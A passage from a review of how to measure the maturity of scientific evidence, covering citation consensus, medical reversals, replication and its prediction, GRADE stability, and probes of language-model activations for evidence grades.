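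However, criticism that appears elsewhere is easy to miss. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* examined published letters that criticise particular papers. The letters received only a small fraction of the citations their targets did. It found no evidence that a letter changed how often scientists later cited its target, so a paper can keep collecting citations for years after someone has pointed out its flaws.

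### Why independent support counts for more

Even a perfect measure of agreement would not show whether the papers that agree are right. Testing that requires results from outside the literature. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, found many such results in LINCS L1000, a project in which robots exposed human cells to thousands of drugs and other agents and measured the cells' gene activity.

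Danchev and colleagues matched these data to 51,292 published claims that a certain drug raises or lowers the activity of a certain gene. The literature contained 60,159 findings in favour of these claims and only 4,253 against. The findings agreed much more than the cell data did, where just 41% of the effects held up across different conditions. The researchers suspect that scientists often did not publish results that contradicted earlier work.

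To measure support, they added one to the count on each side and fitted the kind of Beta distribution used in the first section's toy example. They summarised it by a cautious lower bound, which the true level of support exceeds with 95% probability. Sixteen papers for a claim and none against give a bound of 0.84. The bound rises with both the amount of evidence and the agreement within it, but it combines them in one number. One paper for and none against gives 0.22, and so do four for and five against, although the first claim is emerging and the second is contested.

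The next step was to check how often effects that held across conditions in L1000 matched the published direction. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the results are given as a percentage improvement over chance.

| Support in the literature | Improvement on chance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Very high (6.9 supporting papers on average) | 45.5% | 21.8% to 74.2% |
| High (3.3 supporting papers on average) | 34.5% | 20.2% to 50.3% |
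| Moderate | 16.2% | 9.8% to 22.9% |
| Low (a single paper) | 19.0% | 16.9% to 21.2% |

Claims from single papers had the right direction 60.1% of the time, and an improvement of 45.5% works out at roughly 73%. These figures are not comparable with the success rates of projects that repeat individual experiments. Claims with moderate support, which also required more than one paper, did no better than claims from a single paper. The advantage appeared only at about three papers and above. Claims that the published findings mostly opposed did worse than chance.

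Some of the advantage was already present in the first study, which alone had the right direction 72% of the time for claims that later gained high or very high support. Scientists may be more likely to follow up a correct finding, or to publish the follow-up when it works. Either way, a large number of papers is partly a sign that the claim was sound to begin with.

Agreement between papers is also weaker evidence when they share authors. Pairs of papers with an author in common agreed on the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for other pairs. Yet claims with overlapping authors replicated less often, which suggests that the extra agreement did not come from better work. Among 2,493 claims supported by several papers, the odds of replication were 6.3 times higher at the most independent end of the sample than at the least independent end. The figure was about the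 same whether independence was measured by authors or by methods.

Agreement among independent teams is stronger evidence than the same number of papers from one team. Suppose that any one team gets the direction of an effect right 70% of the time, and that both directions seem equally likely before we see any studies. If five independent teams all report an increase, the probability that they are right is 0.7⁵/(0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or 98.6%. If a single team publishes five papers using the same cells and the same flawed method, the last four add nothing and the probability stays at 70%. Real cases fall between these extremes. Independent teams can also share a mistake, so it helps if they use different methods.

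Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2020), in *Detecting signal from science*, took the idea further by trying to predict experimental results from the literature. They used two programs to extract claims that one gene raises or lowers the activity of another, each drawing on about 200,000 abstracts. They then described each claim by features such as the number and size of the separate author communities that had studied it and its position in the network of known interactions. They again used L1000 as the test, this time with experiments that forced one gene to be unusually active.

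Predictions of an interaction's direction reached an AUROC of 0.67 for claims from one program and 0.63 for claims from the other, only modestly better than guessing. Predictions of whether there was any consistent effect were less accurate, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.54. Claims were more often right when many communities had studied them, and more often wrong when one community dominated or the papers shared authors, institutions and references. The prestige of the journal or institution didn't help predict whether a claim was right.

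These two studies should count as fewer than two independent studies by their own standard, since Rzhetsky and Evans worked on both and both rely on L1000. They also cover one narrow type of claim. But the principle isn't specific to genes, and it applies equally to papers that share a dataset, as in the first section.

### Two consensuses from one literature

Counts are even less reliable when they come from people who choose citations to win an argument. *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses* (Beers, Nguyễn and colleagues, 2023) compared how scientists and "science communicators" cited research on face masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Communicators included anyone who explained the science to the public, from hospitals and journalists to conspiracy theorists. The researchers found these communicators through links in a collection of 5 million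 Twitter posts.

Scientists urged readers to disregard the cited work, at least in part, in only 32 of the 2,426 citations (1.3%) in 80 highly cited papers. Communicators did so in 89 of 1,496 citations (6%), and the rate was 9% on websites that opposed masks or reported negative findings about them. The two groups differed more in which papers they cited together. Scientists grouped papers by subject, such as the physics of mask materials or the spread of disease in hospitals, while communicators grouped largely the same papers by whether they seemed to support or oppose masks.

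Anti-mask sites often cited a 2015 hospital trial that cautioned against cloth masks. Its lead author published at least ten pieces in favour of masks during the pandemic. A citation count would show none of this and would rise by one for each anti-mask site that used the trial.

The two sides sometimes cited the same paper. A pro-mask site cited one widely shared study as finding that surgical masks blocked nearly all droplets and even some of the much finer particles called aerosols. An anti-mask site quoted the same study as showing that masks reduced influenza virus in droplets "but not in aerosols". Beers and colleagues therefore think that readers saw a wider gap between the two sides than the citation data suggest.

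Shwed and Bearman's method would find two camps among the websites, indicating a live controversy. It would also find groups among the scientific papers, but these would be specialities. Beers and colleagues established that the public split over masks didn't copy a similar split among scientists. They don't claim to have proved that masks work, and the research was still developing at the time. A language model could easily confuse public disagreement with scientific disagreement, because it learns from websites as well as journals.

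### Language models as readers

Shwed and Bearman avoided reading the papers because that required experts. A language model can now read them cheaply, so the remaining questions are whether it reads them well and how to combine its judgements.

One paper, even a well-chosen one, is not enough to judge a scientific claim. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) introduces ProClaim-eval, a set of claims labelled as supported or refuted based on evidence that database curators had recorded. When a model judged each claim from one abstract that experts had picked as a reference, it matched the label 60.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

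Cheng and colleagues had models read a whole field. They chose high-temperature superconductivity because it is contested, and proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, about 17,900.
2. Software sorted the abstracts into topics, and physicists refined these into nine possible mechanisms.
3. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini scored how far each paper supported each mechanism, from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (full support). Its instructions included about 25 examples that physicists had scored, some of them papers that took no position.
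4. A model also recorded what evidence each paper used and which materials it studied.

Only 5,446 papers supported any mechanism, and they supported 1.79 each on average. The scores change over time in a believable way. The conventional explanation, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, dominated the early decades. After copper-based superconductors were discovered in the late 1980s, it lost support to several rivals, above all magnetic fluctuations and strong repulsion between electrons. Support for each mechanism also depends on the material, so the literature has no single consensus answer to what causes high-temperature superconductivity.

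The team then gave more weight to papers with many citations and to those with newer techniques. A 20-year-old technique counts about 37% as much as a new one. Under this weighting, support for the conventional explanation fell even for chemical elements, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that this drop may reveal emerging reinterpretations. Another possibility is that recent papers dwell on the exceptions, because the conventional theory works best for the elements and scientists seldom write papers to defend what everybody accepts. The weighting also ignores whether papers share authors. Danchev's results suggest that correcting for shared authors would be better than correcting for a lack of citations.

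Cheng and colleagues checked the method by rewording the instructions and abstracts, varying the randomness of the model's output, and trying other OpenAI models, up to gpt-5.4. The overall pattern of scores stayed much the same, with the largest differences between models. But these checks used 50 random papers, and only about 30% of the full set supported any mechanism, so perhaps 15 of the 50 had much to test. The checks also measure consistency rather than accuracy, and five models from one company could make the same mistake. Their main evidence for accuracy is that the broad patterns match what physicists already believe. They acknowledge that the system doesn't fully separate findings from authors' interpretations, and that it can't distinguish supportive citations from critical ones, which was Bruggeman's objection in 2012.

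*Quantifying Scientific Consensus in Biomedical Hypotheses via LLM-Assisted Literature Screening*, a 2026 preprint, examines one hypothesis at a time. The model must decide whether each paper in a chosen set supports or contradicts the hypothesis, without relying on what it learned in training. Combining several models made the results more stable and slightly more precise.

This system was tested against known answers. It did well on BioNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a piece of biomedical evidence supports or contradicts a hypothesis. It also did well on several well-established biological hypotheses, but this is weaker evidence, because when nearly all the papers agree, a model that always answered "supports" would do well too. A harder test would use a contested hypothesis and compare the system's answers with those of specialists who read the same papers and recorded whether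 each one supports or contradicts it.

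## How often accepted findings fail, and whether failure can be predicted

The most direct way to test a label such as "settled" is to see how often later, better evidence overturns the claims that carry it. Researchers who have counted such failures in medicine and the social sciences report rates from about 4% to about 50%. The rates vary this much largely because the researchers counted different things.

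### Medical practices that trials overturned

A *reversal* happens when later and stronger evidence overturns an established practice or finding. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017. They found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices and narrowed them down in three steps:

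1. They set aside 1,373 trials of new practices, which left 1,644 trials of practices already in use.
2. They set aside 1,229 of those because the results were positive or inconclusive. In the other 415, the established practice did no better than an older or lesser one.
3. They looked for a systematic review of each practice and dropped 19 cases in which a review contradicted the trial. That left 396 reversals.

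Among the 1,644 trials of established practice, 24% were reversals. The published headline figure is 13% of all the trials, but that denominator should exclude trials of new practices, which can't produce a reversal whatever their result.

Neither figure measures the share of established practices that don't work, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt. Suppose 100 of 1,000 practices are worthless. If researchers test 30 of the worthless ones and 90 of the 900 good ones, 30 of their 120 trials (25%) will end in a reversal, although only 10% of the practices are worthless. Editors of leading journals may add to this bias by preferring trials that overturn common practice. The figures could also understate the share, because researchers may never test a worthless practice that nobody doubts.

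Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted trials rather than practices. Heart bypass surgery on a beating heart appears twice among the 20 examples they describe in detail, because two trials tested it.

"Established" is a weaker word here than "settled", because a practice qualified if a guideline supported it or if there was proof that doctors used it outside trials, even occasionally. One reversal concerned vitamin A for newborns in Africa, for which the World Health Organization had already called the evidence insufficient. Another concerned padded hip protectors for elderly people, which had produced mixed results in earlier trials. Neither claim was settled before the trial, so these reversals are examples of practices adopted before the evidence was strong, rather than of strong evidence failing.

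Compression stockings, the earlier example of GRADE ratings, are also on this list. Stroke guidelines recommended them to prevent deep vein clots, although few trials had tested them in people who had just had a stroke. A trial with 2,527 such patients found clots in 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. The stockings also caused more adverse events. The high grade for stockings on long flights can still be correct, because it applies to healthy travellers, and results from stroke patients are only indirect evidence about them.

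A reversal doesn't always establish the opposite claim. One trial on the list followed 160,921 women to test whether yearly mammograms from about age 40 reduced deaths from breast cancer. The breast cancer death rate in the screened group was 0.83 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.04. That range includes both a reduction of a third and a slight increase, so the trial neither established a benefit nor ruled one out. Across the list, systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals (53%) and were inconclusive on 109 (28%), and the other 78 practices had no review.

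Tayebi Arasteh used a list of 395 overturned practices to test language models. If practices on such a list are labelled "strong evidence" only because doctors had adopted them, many of the labels will be wrong.

### Reversals in cancer care

*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) applied nearly the same method to three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

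| | General medical journals | Cancer journals |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 3,017 | 1,542 |
| Trials of established practice | 1,644 (54%) | 495 (32%) |
| Reversals | 396 | 64 |
| Reversals as a share of all trials | 13% | 4% |
| Reversals as a share of trials of established practice | 24% | 13% |

Reversals look three times as common in general medicine as in cancer care by the first measure, but less than twice as common by the second. Much of the apparent difference arises because cancer journals publish more trials of new treatments. Two thirds of the trials in the denominator of the 4% figure tested practices not yet in use, yet Haslam and colleagues take the figure as a sign that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them.

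The overturned cancer practices had been in use for a median of nine years, and one for 50. Haslam and colleagues observe that most had little published research behind them when doctors adopted them, and 41 of the 64 had no meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of several others). Sometimes a trial did come first, as with olaratumab, a drug for a rare group of cancers called sarcomas. US regulators approved it in 2016 based on one small randomised trial, but in 2019 a larger trial found that it didn't lengthen survival. By the definitions in the first section, the claim that olaratumab extends life was still emerging when thousands of patients received the drug as if the claim were settled.

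Sometimes an accepted finding fails but a narrower version of it holds. Regulators approved the drugs erlotinib and gefitinib for advanced lung cancer in general, but several later trials found no gain in survival. Further research showed that the drugs help patients whose tumours carry certain mutations. A dataset that labelled erlotinib for lung cancer only as "reversed" would be wrong about those patients.

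### Reviews that changed their conclusions

Systematic reviews offer another way to count failures. When Cochrane updates a review, reviewers repeat the search and add any new studies, so anyone can compare the old conclusion with the new one. The published rates of change differ widely. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2019), in *The risk of conclusion change in systematic review updates can be estimated*, found changed conclusions in 20 of 63 updates (32%). *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* found changed conclusions in 8 of 204 (4%).

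The lower figure comes from the more representative sample, since that study began with all the reviews Cochrane published in 2010, whereas Bashir and colleagues needed examples to train a prediction program. But 111 of the 204 updates in the 2010 sample added no new trials to the review's main meta-analysis, so their conclusions were unlikely to change. Only 60 clearly did. Even if all eight changes came from those 60, the rate would be 13%, still well below 32%.

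Many reviews conclude that there is too little evidence to say whether a treatment works. If an update reaches the same conclusion, the review counts as stable even though the claim is still unsettled.

### Replications in the social sciences

A *replication* tests an earlier claim with new data. The largest recent set of replications comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology.

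On the main measure, a replication succeeded if it gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. Some papers supplied several claims, so the team also gave every paper equal weight, which lowers the rate to 49.3%. With the same weighting, replications gave a significant result with an opposing pattern for 9.7% of papers and no significant effect for about 40%.

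The effects were also smaller in the replications than in the original studies. Among those the team could express as correlations, the median fell from 0.25 to 0.10. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, and one of 0.10 accounts for 1%.

The replication success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most lenient definition pools the original data with the new data, so a strong original result can outweigh a weak replication. The strictest requires the original effect to fall within the replication's confidence interval, so a replication can fail even if it finds a larger effect than the original.

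Selection also affects these numbers. The papers were sampled at random, but which replications went ahead depended on money, feasibility and willing researchers. Of 1,500 eligible papers, replications were started for 198 and finished for 164. The team also chose only positive results, and some of those effects were bound to shrink when replicated, because an effect overestimated by chance is more likely to reach statistical significance.

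The replications were large by the usual standard, with a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. But that standard is misleading if the original study overestimated the effect. A study of about 330 people has a 99.6% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 but only a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10, so a real effect of the smaller size would fail to replicate more often than not.

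### Why a failed replication is not a reversal

SCORE tested claims as individual papers reported them, whether or not other studies supported them. The 49.3% therefore says more about emerging claims than about settled ones. One failed replication should also move these two kinds of claim by very different amounts. Suppose that a replication detects a real effect 90% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time:

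- A claim that started with a probability of 50% falls to about 10% after one failure.
- A claim that started at 98% falls to about 84%.

If the effect, assuming it exists, is so small that the replication has only a 44% chance of detecting it, a failed replication lowers the probability of the first claim to 37% instead of 10%. So even for an emerging claim, one failure may leave the question open.

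Researchers can also disagree about whether the new study tested the same claim. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its subject. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of whatever country the participants live in. The right choice depends on why Obama mattered to the original result, and the replicators may guess wrong.

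*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) argues that neither one published analysis nor one replication of it should decide whether a claim is true. Pooling the published studies in a meta-analysis doesn't fully solve the problem. The same paper notes that meta-analyses differ in a consistent direction from large, preregistered replications (those whose plans were published before the data were collected), as one would expect if journals favour some results over others. A claim can therefore have many papers supporting it that all overstate it.

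The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes SCORE's tests of two other ways a finding can fail. When researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data, 74% of 143 papers gave at least approximately the same result. When independent analysts chose their own methods for the same data, 74% of their analyses reached the original conclusion. These two measures and replication were only weakly related. Replication alone is therefore a poor measure of a finding's credibility, and a worse one of the maturity of the evidence.

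### How well people predict replication

If some claims are sounder than others, a good judge should be able to predict which ones will replicate. SCORE collected such predictions using two methods. In *Replication Markets*, participants filled in surveys and traded assets whose value depended on whether a claim replicated, and the organisers treated the market price as the probability of replication. In *repliCATS*, small groups held structured discussions of each claim, and the organisers combined the members' estimates mathematically.

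In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026), the markets and the groups each had a median AUROC of 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing. The markets classified 73% of claims correctly and the groups 68%. People made forecasts for 3,000 papers, but only 37 replications were available to check them, so the difference in accuracy is about two claims.

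These forecasters could draw on knowledge of the subject, the authors' reputations and much else, but it's not clear how much that helped. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares prediction markets with a simple statistical measure called predictive power. In a pooled sample of replication projects, their Brier scores were nearly the same, at 0.216 for the measure and 0.220 for the markets. Both are slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always answering 0.5.

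### How well machines predict it

SCORE's three automated systems did worse. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems' inputs as a large set of claims, human judgements of them and a limited number of replication outcomes. One system, Synthetic Markets, replaced human traders with bots. Others used measurable features of papers, networks of linked facts, or software that broke a paper's argument into parts.

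The designers built the systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim. The forecasts roughly matched the overall spread of human judgements, but they did not separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't. A system can match the spread and still be useless if it gives the high forecasts to the wrong claims.

The Center for Open Science then launched a public competition in 2025, the Predicting Replicability Challenge. Teams received a list of claims with metadata, plus hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects as training data. They could use any automated method, including language models, agents and other machine learning. For each claim, they submitted an estimated probability that it would replicate.

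| Round | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams whose best model beat 0.25 | Gap between top-rated and bottom-rated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 percentage points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 percentage points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 percentage points |

The last column compares the fifth of claims that the models rated highest with the fifth they rated lowest. In round 2, 78% of the top-rated claims replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom-rated ones. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, shows the same pattern with a different measure, as the median AUROC rose from 0.53 in round 1 to 0.66 in round 2. It reports that the best round 2 models matched or outperformed earlier attempts to predict whether these claims would replicate, depending on the comparison.

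The results may have improved partly because the organisers released the round 1 outcomes before round 2. Both sets of claims came from SCORE, so the teams could train on very similar material. The round 3 claims came from a different programme, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior, and the results got worse. We'd expect this if some of what the models had learned applied only to SCORE.

To explain the decline, the Center for Open Science splits the Brier score into three parts:

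Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

*Uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of claims that replicated, and it was almost the same in all three rounds. *Resolution* measures how much the replication rate differs between claims with high and low forecasts, and it fell a little in round 3. *Calibration error* measures how far the forecasts were from the actual rates. It probably contributed more than resolution to the worse score in round 3, since the claims with the most confident forecasts replicated much less often than predicted.

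The teams may also have expected too many successes, because about 55% of the claims in the previous round had replicated. That alone would be a small mistake, since a forecaster who answered 0.55 for every claim in round 3 would score 0.248 + (0.55 − 0.46)², or about 0.257, slightly worse than 0.25. Chance could also explain part of the drop, as there were only 41 claims.

These comparisons slightly overstate the teams' accuracy. In round 1, each team could submit up to three sets of forecasts, and the figures for all rounds use each team's best set, which nobody could have identified before the results came in. After round 2, the Center for Open Science wrote that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a practical way of evaluating research. Seven of 15 teams scored above 0.25 in the final round, so the field hasn't reached that standard.

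Even a perfect forecaster of replication would not be grading maturity, since a single probability can't separate an emerging claim from a contested one.

### Predicting which reviews will change

Forecasts of whether a systematic review's conclusions will change come closer to measuring maturity, because they concern a whole body of evidence. Bashir and colleagues trained a program on their 63 pairs of reviews and updates. With information about the new trials, it had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for a version with fewer features. It identified three quarters of the reviews whose conclusions changed, but 57% of its warnings were false alarms. The size of the new trials was the most useful information.

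*A rule-based approach for automatically extracting data from systematic reviews* (2020) reports an AUROC of 0.80 and an accuracy of 80.8% for predicting whether a review's conclusions would change. Its program used the number of trials and participants, a "coverage score" based on the participants, and the time between searches. The coverage score helped most. Accuracy is less informative than AUROC here because a program that always predicted no change would be 96% accurate on a sample like the 2010 reviews, where 4% of conclusions changed.

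Both programs did fairly well without understanding the medicine. This fits the toy example in the first section, where the verdict changed most when the new evidence was large compared with the old. A language model asked how settled a claim is could start with the same simple facts: how many people have been studied so far, and how many more an ongoing trial will add.

### Do higher grades fail less often?

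None of these failure rates is broken down by evidence grade, and that is what it would take to validate a set of maturity labels. A proper study would need:

- a large set of claims, all graded before the new evidence arrives
- the same follow-up period for every grade, such as five years
- a record of how much new evidence each claim received, since a claim that nobody tests again can't fail
- a definition of failure that the researchers fix in advance and apply without knowing the grades

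Several studies meet some of these conditions. The most useful is *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, 2024). It checked whether the main results of 150 Cochrane reviews kept their direction and level of statistical significance after an update between 2016 and 2021 added new data. The confidence intervals in this table are approximations based on the counts.

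| Original GRADE rating | Reviews | Unchanged after the update | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% | 78% to 98% |
| Moderate | 45 | 75.6% | 61% to 86% |
| Low | 48 | 64.6% | 50% to 77% |
| Very low | 28 | 75.0% | 57% to 87% |

High-certainty evidence changed in 7% of cases and lower-graded evidence in about 29%, so the top grade helps predict stability. The three lower grades are hard to tell apart, and "very low" evidence changed no more often than "moderate" evidence. One possible reason is that very weak evidence often shows no significant effect, and a few more small studies leave it that way. The measure counts this as stability, even though the new studies add little knowledge.

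The reasons for lowering a grade may be more informative than the grade itself. Djulbegovic and colleagues also sorted the reviews by how many kinds of limitation, such as imprecision or risk of bias, the reviewers had recorded. The result was unchanged in 93.2% of reviews with none, 74.5% with one, 68.2% with two and 61.5% with three. Unlike the figures for the grades, these fall with each additional limitation, which is another argument for keeping the reasons in a dataset.

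*High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from an overlapping team, examined changes in evidence grades across 207 pairs of reviews. The odds of low or very low certainty evidence rising to moderate or high were about twice the odds of moderate or high certainty evidence falling to low or very low. Of the 39 reviews that began with very low certainty, nine rose to moderate or high, while no review fell from moderate or high to very low. However, the estimated effects shifted by similar amounts whether the grade rose or fell, and the direction of the effect changed in only six reviews, so a low grade is a poor reason to assume that the estimate is wrong.

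Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, took a less favourable view of the grades. They started with 37 Cochrane reports whose evidence had ended up with a high grade. They cut off each body of evidence at earlier points in time, which gave 160 partial versions, and had researchers grade these as if the later studies didn't exist. This let them check whether the early estimate had stayed close to the final one.

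Among the versions graded high, 71% to 76% of estimates were stable, depending on the definition, while experts in an earlier survey had expected at least 86%. The experts were too pessimistic about estimates with "insufficient" evidence. They expected no more than a third to be stable, but 54% were, even by the strictest definition. The grades separated stable from unstable estimates with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.58.

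Those figures probably understate how well the grades work. Every topic in the sample eventually produced strong evidence, so the study left out weak early findings that were never followed by strong evidence. It also had only 17 versions with a high grade. Unlike the GRADE Handbook, the study reports how far raters agree. Its inter-rater reliability was 0.56, which it describes as moderate. If two trained people often grade the same evidence differently, the grades can't predict very precisely how that evidence will hold up.

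Guidelines show a similar pattern. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) followed 619 of the strongest recommendations in American cardiology guidelines to the next edition. The new edition kept 90.5% of those based on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those based on one trial or on observational data, and 73.7% of those based on opinion. Many of the rest were left out of the new edition, perhaps because the treatment was obsolete or the advice too obvious to repeat. According to NEJM Journal Watch, guideline writers downgraded or reversed only 3.8% of the recommendations based on several trials. Of these figures, 3.8% is probably the closest to a failure rate for settled medical claims, though the time between editions varied and guideline writers may be reluctant to overrule an earlier edition.

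Small sample sizes are the main obstacle to finer comparisons between grades. A study needs roughly 330 claims in each grade to distinguish a failure rate of 25% from one of 35%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Djulbegovic and colleagues had 48 reviews with low certainty and 28 with very low certainty. Cochrane's revised reviews, which researchers have also turned into question sets for language models, could supply more cases as they accumulate. These reviews could also test a model's own labels, if the model assigned the labels before the new evidence came out and its training data didn't contain the answers.

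## Whether models carry an internal signal of evidence strength

A model's activations might contain information about evidence strength that is missing from its answers. Researchers can look for this information with a probe, the simple classifier described in the first section. They developed the method mainly to study truth, and several of the problems they found also arise when studying evidence strength.

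### Lessons from truth probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, and Burns and colleagues did something similar without labelled examples. In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark reported that same year that a single direction in the activations separated true statements from false ones across several topics.

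Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, review this history and explain part of the conflict. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", using four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on such sentences but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. At those layers, the direction that separates true from false depends on whether the sentence contains "not". From the middle layers onwards, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence.

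A probe can do very well on its own dataset while detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, rather than whether the statement is true. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task from its training labels, in which case its success is weak evidence of what the activations represent.

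### A probe for evidence grades

In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh ran the most direct search to date for a signal of evidence strength, using 22 open-weight models. Twelve were general models, six had extra medical training, and four had learned to reason step by step from the outputs of other models. The study used 45,134 clinical claims, which software compiled from six public sources without manual checking. Four of the sources supply evidence grades for 20,611 claims, converted to a common scale of high, moderate, low and very low.

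The model reads a claim with no question attached, and the probe uses the activations at the claim's last token, because only that token's activations can draw on the whole claim. The probe is a logistic regression that converts these activations into four probabilities, one for each grade. It uses the layer of the model that works best on a separate set of claims.

To place each claim on a single scale, Tayebi Arasteh computes an expected grade:

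*s* = Σ *r* × *p*(*r*)

Here *r* is the rank of a grade, for example from 1 for very low to 4 for high, and *p*(*r*) is the probability that the probe assigns to it. If the probe assigns 10% to very low, 50% to low, 30% to moderate and 10% to high, the expected grade is 0.1 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.4, a little above low.

The median AUROC was 71.8 (range 69.5 to 75.7). Probes trained on shuffled labels had a median of 44.8, so the real probes had learned some pattern linking activations to grades. The expected grade also rose with the actual grade, with a median rank correlation of 0.37 (0 means no relation and 1 means the two orderings match perfectly).

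Larger models did no better. In the Qwen3 family, AUROC fell from 75.7 at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.4 at 14 billion, then recovered to 72.5 at 32 billion. Medical training made no reliable difference, and the reasoning models scored about two points lower than the rest. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models stay closer to the surface wording, which a simple probe can read easily. Overfitting could also explain the lack of improvement with size, because larger models usually have more numbers in each layer's activations, so a probe trained on the same claims has more room to fit noise.

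### What the models said when asked

Tayebi Arasteh also asked each model to rate the evidence for every test claim with one of the four grades. Without examples in the prompt, sixteen models gave usable answers, and the median accuracy of their stated grades was 22.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. With eight worked examples, median accuracy was 21.8%. The probe's median accuracy was about 47%, and it was on average 25 to 27 percentage points more accurate than the stated grades.

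These accuracies are hard to interpret because the grades are unevenly distributed. The test set contains 77 high, 761 moderate, 1,501 low and 754 very low claims, so always answering "low" would be right 48.5% of the time. Only three of the 22 probes beat that figure. Always answering "moderate" would score 24.6%, and always answering "high" would score 2.5%. A stated accuracy of 22% could therefore reflect little more than which words a model favours.

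The comparison also gives the probe a large advantage. It learned from 14,425 graded claims, and so also learned how common each grade is, while the models were given at most eight. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that better prompts or light training might narrow the gap.

Rank correlation is a better measure here, since a model can't raise it just by favouring a common grade. The correlation between the stated grades and the labels was −0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them, so the two were almost unrelated. How to interpret this failure depends on the labels, which also have problems.

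### Is the probe reading evidence or wording?

Differences in length, hedging and how common the words are between strongly and weakly supported claims can't fully explain the probe's success. A classifier that used only those three features did 11.3 points worse than the probe.

The claims' vocabulary alone can predict their grades. Tayebi Arasteh trained a second classifier on the claims' words and short strings of characters, giving more weight to the rarer ones. It used no medical knowledge and no language model, yet its AUROC was 78.9, higher than the probe's for all 22 models. It was also 8 to 9 points better at ordering pairs of claims with different grades, even when the two claims used similar words. The probe's score is therefore no evidence that the models represent the strength of evidence beyond what the vocabulary reveals.

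The result doesn't rule out such a representation. When Tayebi Arasteh added the word counter's score to the activations, AUROC was 5.6 points lower than with the word counter alone. A well-fitted combination could match the word counter without using the activations, so the drop suggests overfitting. The test may therefore have missed information that the activations contain.

After adjustment for the word counter's score, the probe's rank correlation with the grade was still 0.11. The study reports that this was not significant in any of the models, which is surprising because an ordinary test with 3,093 claims would detect a correlation of about 0.04. The probe may still be detecting a small signal beyond vocabulary.

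### Does the signal transfer?

If the probe had found a general sign of strong evidence, it should also have worked on claims graded by a different body. Tayebi Arasteh trained it on two of three grading systems and tested it on the third, where its AUROC was 52.0, no better than guessing. On medical topics left out of training, the AUROC ranged from 38.7 for excessive drinking to 100 for cardiovascular disease, with a median of 58.0. The highest scores came on topics whose claims all shared one source.

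This rules out using the probe as a general-purpose grader. It is weaker evidence about the models, because the grading systems measure different things, and a model that tracked one perfectly might still fail on another. Two of the systems also supply only 346 claims between them, so the probe had very little training data when it was tested on the third.

The source of a claim probably explains much of the main result too. When Tayebi Arasteh trained and tested the probe within a single source, the median AUROC fell to 59.9. That is above chance, so the probe detects more than the source, but the remaining signal is weak.

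A faint signal could still produce the score of 71.8, which is the average of four AUROCs, one for each grade against the rest. Most of the "high" claims describe overturned practices, and these descriptions have a median length of 130 words, compared with 22 for the trial findings that make up most of the other grades. If the probe identified the "high" claims perfectly, the other three grades would need to average only 62.4 to produce the overall score.

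### Is it truth under another name?

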